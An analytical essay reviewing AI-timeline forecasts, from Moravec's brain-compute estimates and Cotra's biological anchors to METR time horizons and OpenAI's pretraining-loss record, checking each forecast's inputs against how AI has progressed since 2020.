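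His imaginary Moravec replies that two errors of a factor of ten, both in the same direction, would shift the date by only about seven years. The arithmetic is right for a 12-month doubling time, and it happens to match the hundredfold error in Bostrom's firing rate. But it only shows that the hardware date is robust. If R is far from the brain figure, or no known program works at all, the AI date can be wrong by any amount. (Yudkowsky's own hardware history is off too. He wrote that supercomputers reached Moravec's 10^13 operations per second in 2008, when Blue Gene/L was already more than ten times faster in 2005.)

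Yudkowsky was confident that someone with enough knowledge could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do many things at once, and a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their steps in turn. Slow processors can't always imitate a fast one, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Precise hardware can likewise imitate noisy hardware more easily than the reverse. These are good reasons to think R could eventually fall below the brain figure, but they don't show how soon researchers would learn enough for that to happen.

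Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Carlsmith's report, defended the hardware-based approach in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that progress depends on computing, human research and time. But the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human effort had grown by only a few, and he thought hardware got the larger share of the credit under plausible ways of dividing it. More computing also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments and try methods that only work at large scale.

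Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". He conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and that Moravec and Kurzweil had not expected the fall in computing prices to slow. It slowed once chipmakers could no longer make transistors smaller and faster without using more power. But he said that an AI boom that depended heavily on computing had arrived "in the right region of compute space". He also credited Moravec with expecting that reaching human-level AI would take much more computing than a single lifetime of learning.

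Another reader objected that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't make algorithms unimportant, because even a constant number of researchers keeps adding knowledge. The reader doubted that a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched phrases to stock replies, could compete with GPT-3 however much hardware it ran on. A defender of Shulman's position answered that each algorithm benefits from extra computing only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point, so performance can keep improving as computing grows.

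AlexNet gives some support to both sides. If researchers in the 1970s had known how to build it, their 1-MIPS computers would have needed about 15,000 years to train it, counting one instruction as one FLOP. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. For a network like AlexNet, at least, such a breakthrough would not have been enough, which favours Shulman. But Blue Gene/L could have trained AlexNet in half an hour, seven years before the network existed. Yudkowsky's objection explains that delay, which a forecaster who looked only at hardware could not have explained.

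Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when computing grows slowly, because researchers' knowledge then has more time to affect the date. If computing doubles every 30 months, a 1,000-fold error in R moves the date by 25 years. Between AlexNet and FLAN, the computing used to train AI doubled every five months, and at that rate the same error moves the date by about four years. Shulman similarly expected a high chance of advanced AI while spending was rising quickly, and a lower chance per year afterwards if growth in computing stalled.

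## Cotra's biological anchors and how the forecast turned out

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train what she called transformative AI, meaning AI that raises the world economy's growth rate from about 3 percent a year to 30. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make it affordable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her draft report as a likely major influence on AI safety researchers.

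### From the brain figure to a training run

Cotra started with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which was also Carlsmith's central figure. Human-made devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and she expected AI designs to be less efficient than brains too. She therefore assumed a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed.

She then estimated the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. An ordinary network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input it processes. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough. People speak about 2.5 words per second and take 0.1 to 0.25 seconds to react, and a synapse receives a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. Multiplying the FLOP per input by the inputs per second gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about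 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

Larger networks also need more training examples. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

Here F is the compute needed to run the model, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of examples, where K is about 1,700. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether it did well. That might be one second for predicting the next word and a year for running a business.

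One of her examples is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 10^11 FLOP/s and 3 × 10^9 parameters:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it. For a transformative model with a horizon of one year, the same formula gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, twice her median for long horizons. (Her medians for short and medium horizons are about 20 and 7 times lower than this simple arithmetic gives.)

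### The six anchors

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and existing training methods were far less efficient. GPT-3 had processed as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years. Researchers might therefore have to train a model until it developed a better way of learning than the one used to train it. Natural selection produced efficient learners over whole generations, so comparing two models might also take months or years of experience, which would make the horizon length that long.

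But there could be shortcuts, because people can reward a model for sensible intermediate steps, and skills it learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat people in matches of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes.

Cotra used a simple calculation to show how much the average horizon depends on the mix of training tasks. Suppose that tasks range from one second to 32 years, in steps of a factor of ten. A fraction q of the examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. She split the possibilities into three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, and added three more based on other biological quantities.

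The lifetime anchor starts with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by age 32. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more experience than people and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

The genome anchor keeps the running compute of 10^16 FLOP/s and horizons of years, but replaces the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution only had to find a compact set of instructions for building a brain, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted this because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. The anchor also implied that the video-game model would have cost only about $2 million, but researchers had tried to build such models without success.

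The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra treated the typical ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 synapses, and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later account, gives 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high.

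| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times a brain's computing to age 32 | 10^28 after adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
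| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra saw the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and thought there was an 80 percent chance that this much compute, or less, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected shortcuts to reduce the horizon from months to hours or days.

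Cotra also adjusted for what companies had already tried. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and she reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, somebody would probably have built it. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

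### When the compute becomes affordable

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t for which

S(t) × D(t) × A(t) ≥ R

where S is the most that anyone will spend on a training run, D is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020, and R is the compute needed with the methods of 2020. The left-hand side is effective compute. Yudkowsky had complained that early forecasters had a graph for hardware and none for knowledge, and A is Cotra's attempt at the second graph.

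Her best guess was that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, but the total gain by 2100 was capped at 100-fold for the lifetime anchor and 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

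Cotra had a probability distribution for R, so the model gives a probability by each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are the chances that the compute will be affordable, not that transformative AI will have arrived. But *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's own median for transformative AI as 2050, only two years earlier than the model's median for compute.

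In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called her numbers "very much in flux" and said that she had concentrated on the structure of the model. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The question that turned out to be most important came from a reader in the comments, who asked whether she still thought algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency, since newer data suggested one year.

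### How the inputs did

Nobody can judge the 2052 date yet, because it is a long way off and the world economy isn't growing by 30 percent a year. But forecasters can compare the growth rates Cotra projected with what has happened since 2020.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using figures from John Crox's report card from a year earlier. He reported that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6. Physical compute accounted for a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms for a factor of 3.0. Alexander thought Cotra had been close on spending and prices. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she had expected to contribute a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

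The expected growth rate of 3.6 times a year is a rough summary at best. After 2025, Cotra's yearly growth factors for the medium horizon are 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.41 for algorithms. Together these give growth of 2.6 times a year, which slows further as spending and algorithms approach their limits. Effective compute has to grow by an average of only 2.2 times a year to get from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 by 2052. At 3.6 times a year, it would get there in 2040.

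Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built, and because such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

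Her caution explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months means a gain of 1.7 times a year, still well short of three times. Astral Codex Ten attributes this gap to the choice of task. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task as simple as matching AlexNet, while the most advanced AI models still had plenty of room to improve.

Alexander also argued that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. This slightly overstates the effect, because replacing 1.41 with 3.0 in Cotra's rates gives growth of 5.6 times a year, which reaches the medium-horizon anchor in about 2035.

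The measured rate is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher number for a related quantity, how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. Reasoning models make such rates harder to measure, because part of their ability comes from extra computing each time they are used, which training compute doesn't include.

### Davidson's model and the original report card

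Crox's report card was about a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published in 2023 as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Cotra had treated AI progress as the work of people alone. Davidson added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up further progress. In the abstract, he estimates that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. The feedback loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Readers can try their own inputs in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

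Crox got a date of 2030 by making two changes to Davidson's model. One was to use Epoch AI's measured growth rates, which is the only change Astral Codex Ten reports.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which lies between Cotra's medium and long horizons. Crox instead based his estimate on existing systems, judging that the best models of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could do roughly 2.5 percent of the work of AI research. Using Davidson's estimate of how much more compute the remaining tasks would take, he calculated that full automation would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.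 After allowing for growth to slow after 2025 and trying more and less optimistic inputs, he got dates from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data. If the right number is 1 percent, the requirement rises to 5 × 10^32, which at current growth rates adds only a few months.

His second change also removed the brain from the calculation. Davidson's requirement was in the range of the biological anchors, but Crox's depends on what AI systems can already do. Other forecasters have done the same. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The forecasters set the compute requirement using the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

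### What an error in the brain figure is worth

A tenfold error in the training requirement moves the forecast date by about 1.8 years (1 / log10(3.6)) if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about 1 year if it grows 10.7-fold.

A tenfold error in the brain figure can have a larger effect than that. In Cotra's formula, a larger F also means a larger P, and a model with more parameters needs more examples. For the three horizon anchors, which carry 65 percent of the weight, training compute therefore rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63, and the date moves by 3.2 years at the slower growth rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. For the lifetime and genome anchors, it rises only tenfold. The evolution anchor stays the same, because Cotra calculated it from the nervous systems of worms, not from the human brain.

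The size of the effect should also depend on which part of the brain estimate is wrong. If the brain has ten times as many synapses as Carlsmith assumed, a model of similar design might well need ten times the parameters. But if the synapses are ten times as active, their number stays the same, and there is no obvious reason to add parameters. Under Cotra's fixed ratio of computing to parameters, the parameter count rises tenfold in both cases, which exaggerates the effect of an error in the firing rate.

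If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the horizon anchors rise by a factor of about 4,000, which delays the forecast date by 6.5 years at the slower rate and 3.5 years at the faster one. The error in algorithmic progress, a factor of 1.41 a year instead of 3.0, grows to a factor of about 1,800 within a decade. The brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of about 65 to have as large an effect.

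The next table shows when effective compute reaches the median for each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and growing at a constant rate.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

The anchors differ by a factor of 10^13, but at the faster rate the first and last dates are only 13 years apart. The later dates are less reliable because developers may be unable to sustain that rate. Crox thought that physical compute could grow at its current rate only until about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

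### The argument over what went wrong

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concluded that Cotra's approach had worked but that one bad input had made its forecast wrong. He argued that AI had improved smoothly as effective compute grew, much as she had assumed. He also thought her choice of anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon would hardly change the forecast.

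Critics had objected to the mixture of anchors from the start. In his April 2020 review, David Roodman mainly objected to this "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. In 2026 Alexander's critics sharpened the objection. Averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy estimates of the same thing, but not when the method for producing the estimates is unsound. They saw the nematodes as a sign that it was, since the computing done by individual worms has no obvious connection to how human intelligence evolved. One critic compared Cotra to an economist whose forecast includes a chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would have reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

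The critics are right that cancellation is no evidence for the anchor in the middle, but their argument does less to weaken the forecast date. If the requirement lies anywhere between the lifetime and evolution anchors, rapid growth in effective compute leads to a date before 2040. The anchors give some reason to expect the requirement to fall in that range, though not a strong one, and Cotra herself allowed a 10 percent chance that it was higher.

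Alexander also used METR's measurements to test the horizon anchors. By early 2026, AI systems could complete tasks that take people hours, so he considered the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, ruled out. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs per training example. Cotra described how short-horizon skills could carry over to longer tasks, and a model that learns mostly from short examples and can then do hours of work fits that description. METR's results could therefore support the short-horizon anchor.

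Another dispute is about test-time compute, the computing a model uses to work through a problem after training. Earlier GPT models each took about 100 times as much compute to train as the one before. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet AI kept improving quickly. Alexander's critics said the shift to test-time compute was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because Cotra's model includes only training compute. Alexander thought the shift was too small to count as a new paradigm. Another commenter estimated that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expected the gains to run out once long reasoning became more expensive than hiring a person.

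Training compute alone no longer fully measures what an AI model can do. This is a gap in Cotra's model, but it doesn't explain most of her error, because the growth rates she underestimated are for training.

Yudkowsky was harsher about the whole exercise. He retold a story about a retired engineer who repairs a machine by marking the faulty part with chalk and sends a bill for $500, of which $5 is for the chalk mark and $495 is for knowing where to put it. He argued that any institution can commission a long report with graphs and equations, and that this is the $5 part. He also suspected that such a report would tend to reach a conclusion that didn't shock the people who paid for it.

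Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, had a better experience with the model. He recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he believed and getting a median of about 2030. One objection was that anyone who can get either 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet is probably choosing inputs to match an intuition. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already think.

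His example supports both sides, because the model's structure was good enough to give a much earlier date with better inputs, but Cotra couldn't use it to find out which inputs were better. Before 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out part of the problem, which was that Cotra used single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve, so the model understated the uncertainty about the date. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared her inputs with those of forecasters in a 2022 tournament and found that the estimates of how fast spending would double made the largest difference to the results, while the input that turned out to be most wrong got less attention.

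Yudkowsky's forecast isn't confirmed either. He expected AI sooner partly because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm before the old one succeeded. Astral Codex Ten credits him with expecting earlier dates, but notes that progress so far has come from the paradigm Cotra was extrapolating.

### Old mistakes and new ones

Cotra avoided the worst mistakes of the 1990s. She used a realistic firing rate and separated the compute needed to run a system from the compute needed to train it. She also based her dates on what developers would pay for a training run, not on the fastest supercomputer or a $1,000 machine. And she gave a probability for each year instead of a single date.

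But like the early authors, she took more care over hardware than over software. She had long records of computing prices, but for algorithms she had mainly one study of image recognition. Her hardware forecast did well and her software forecast did badly, as had happened with Bostrom, although he expected the software too early and she expected slower progress than occurred. She also treated the date when the compute becomes affordable as a fair guide to when AI arrives, much as Moravec had done with his hardware dates.

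Cotra's adjustments introduced a new problem, because nearly all of them made her forecast date later. She assumed that the model would need ten times as much computing power as the brain, multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000, lowered the odds that a small training run would be enough, and assumed slower algorithmic progress. Each adjustment had a sensible argument behind it. But while Bostrom's overestimate of the firing rate happened to offset his failure to allow for training, Cotra had no comparable error that made her date earlier.

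## The brain figures against the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters in the 1990s had no capable AI systems to study, so they compared computers with the brain. Today's forecasters can compare the brain with working AI systems, but AI companies keep most of the relevant numbers secret. Many of the figures below are therefore estimates by outsiders, and a few are little better than guesses.

### Four measures

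A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter in use, so

running compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Parameters in sub-networks that a token skips don't count as active.

In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters. If such a model writes 50 tokens per second, it performs

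2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × 50 = 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and about a twentieth of his central figure, 10^15. At the speed of ordinary speech, 2.5 words per second, the model would need only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below his range. Nesov's estimate of the model's size could still be wrong by a factor of two or more, since he had guessed 650 billion parameters until Anthropic released new information in December 2026. But Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an older model with a published 405 billion parameters, gives nearly the same result at the same speed. The formula leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text.

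Nesov assumed that one parameter in eight is active, which implies 3.6 × 10^12 parameters in total. The brain has 28 to 280 times as many synapses. The gap in memory is smaller, because engineers usually store a parameter with more bits than a synapse seems to hold. At one byte each, the parameters take up 3.6 terabytes, compared with 59 terabytes for 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each.

Training runs can be compared with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by age 32 on Carlsmith's central figure. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than 100 times the brain's total. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP,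 or 500 times the brain's total. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's biggest models also used more than 10^26 FLOP, and expects a run that the company has postponed to January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27.

When a company publishes too little about a language model, Epoch AI often infers its training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error hardly matters here, because the uncertainty about how much computing a brain does in a lifetime is far larger. The unit is also slightly vague, because McCandlish's figure could count 8-bit or 16-bit operations, and chips perform 8-bit operations two to four times as fast.

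The largest difference is in the amount of language each learns from. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day without a pause would hear about 1.7 billion words by age 32. Four hours a day is probably more realistic and gives about 400 million. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B implies 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words.

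| Measure | Brain | AI system | AI relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running compute | 10^15 FLOP/s (range 10^13 to 10^17) | Claude Opus 4 at 50 tokens per second: 4.5 × 10^13 (guess) | About a twentieth |
| Connections | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | Claude Opus 4: 3.6 × 10^12 parameters (guess) | 28 to 280 times fewer |
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP by age 32 (range 10^22 to 10^26) | Most Claude models of 2026: under 10^26. Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 | Up to 100 times more, and 500 times more |
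| Words | 4 × 10^8 to 1.7 × 10^9 by age 32 | Llama 3.1-405B: 1.2 × 10^13 | 7,000 to 28,000 times more |

The last row would change greatly if it included what people see. Zheng and Meister estimate that one optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second. At that rate, it would carry about 7 × 10^16 bits over the waking hours of 32 years, more than 100 times the raw size of Llama's training text. Most of this visual data is redundant, and nobody knows how much of the rest helps a person learn to reason.

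### What the comparison can show

The first row shows that a system can do a lot of skilled work on much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. This doesn't mean that Carlsmith's figure is too high, because no current system does everything a brain does.

The abilities of current systems are also too uneven for a single threshold. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR updated its tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some measures. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts.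 This works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm.

The same model, using the same amount of compute to run, can therefore be far better than most people at one task and worse than them at another. The difference comes from how developers trained it, which a forecaster can't infer from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

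Users can also now move a single model from far below the brain's computing power to far above it by deciding how much to pay for an answer. Suppose the model with 450 billion active parameters answers a question in 500 tokens. That takes 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP, which a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would do in about half a second. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the total rises to about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 45 seconds of brain time. If 100 copies do this in parallel and the user keeps the best answer, the total is 75 minutes of brain time.

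Twenty-two copies generating 50 tokens per second each together perform 10^15 FLOP/s, and companies already run far more than 22 agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents in the near future if they use cheap models. Moravec and Bostrom pictured one machine matching one brain, so their predicted dates didn't depend on how many copies would run or for how long.

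### Forecasting from what AI can do

Most forecasters have replaced the brain figure with measurements of AI systems. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth per year.

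Forecasters can put this trend into the formula that the early authors used. If AI could transform research once its horizon reached a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, Claude Opus 4.5 was

log2(170 / 4.83) ≈ 5.1 doublings

short of it. That takes 18 months at the faster rate and 36 at the slower one. The threshold is a guess, as it was in the 1990s. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, who wrote *AI 2027*, put the horizon needed for serious self-improvement between a few weeks and a few months, but warns that the matching number on METR's graph could be quite different. A wrong guess again costs little time. At the faster rate, raising the threshold from a week of work to a year delays the date by only 20 months.

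The AI Futures team's own model is more elaborate because it includes AI speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The team revised its dates in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. The team inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold.

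| Trend or model | Date for the AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, on a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
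| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the same model had given quite different results. Kokotajlo's inputs produced the earliest dates, but even his distribution put less than a 4 percent chance on a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The team couldn't determine why the model had been so wrong, but they discovered the error within three months, whereas Moravec's predictions about robots took decades to check.

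Agreement among the dates in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same METR estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned how the estimate is interpreted in late 2026, in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic got the same one-time benefit later, AI assistance may have had little to do with its speedup, and forecasters who expect the acceleration to reinforce itself are extending the wrong trend.

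Epoch AI also examined the earlier speed-up and found one around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Whether AI progress has accelerated can therefore depend on the test.

### Effective compute and OpenAI's loss record

Other forecasters still extrapolate effective compute, as Cotra did. Epoch AI estimates that the physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, but that number is becoming less informative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but it was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement in AI came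 from better algorithms, not just more compute.

The contribution of algorithms is hard to reduce to a single growth rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.9 per year, well below the factor of 3.0 in Crox's report card. However, Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, and some improvements yield large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10 percent of a small run's compute but makes a large run four times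 as efficient.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that avoids some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss is

−(1 / N) × the sum of ln(p) over N tokens

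where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, whether the improvement comes from more compute, better data or better algorithms.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, who now works at METR, analysed it with colleagues. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and then 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 per year. A fall of 0.156 means the model gives the correct token about 17 percent more probability on average. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

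The acceleration may not last. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that the jump could be explained by ordinary human research that was held up and then released together. If so, the average over the whole record is a better guide than the last few months. That average is about 0.05 per year, a little over twice the earlier rate.

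The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that loss and ability can change separately. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's products improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's own loss curve and raises the same limitation.

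In 2026 the mismatch reversed, with loss improving much faster than before while two capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested as an explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, but this is only a hypothesis.

Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027, and he wants companies to use loss to set shared safety limits. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, the same objection he had made to the brain figures.

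The new methods therefore keep the basic structure of the old ones, but their trends are much closer to what forecasters want to predict, since an AI that completes longer tasks is more useful. The threshold is still the weak point, especially for work that METR can't easily score.

### Arguments from the brain's efficiency

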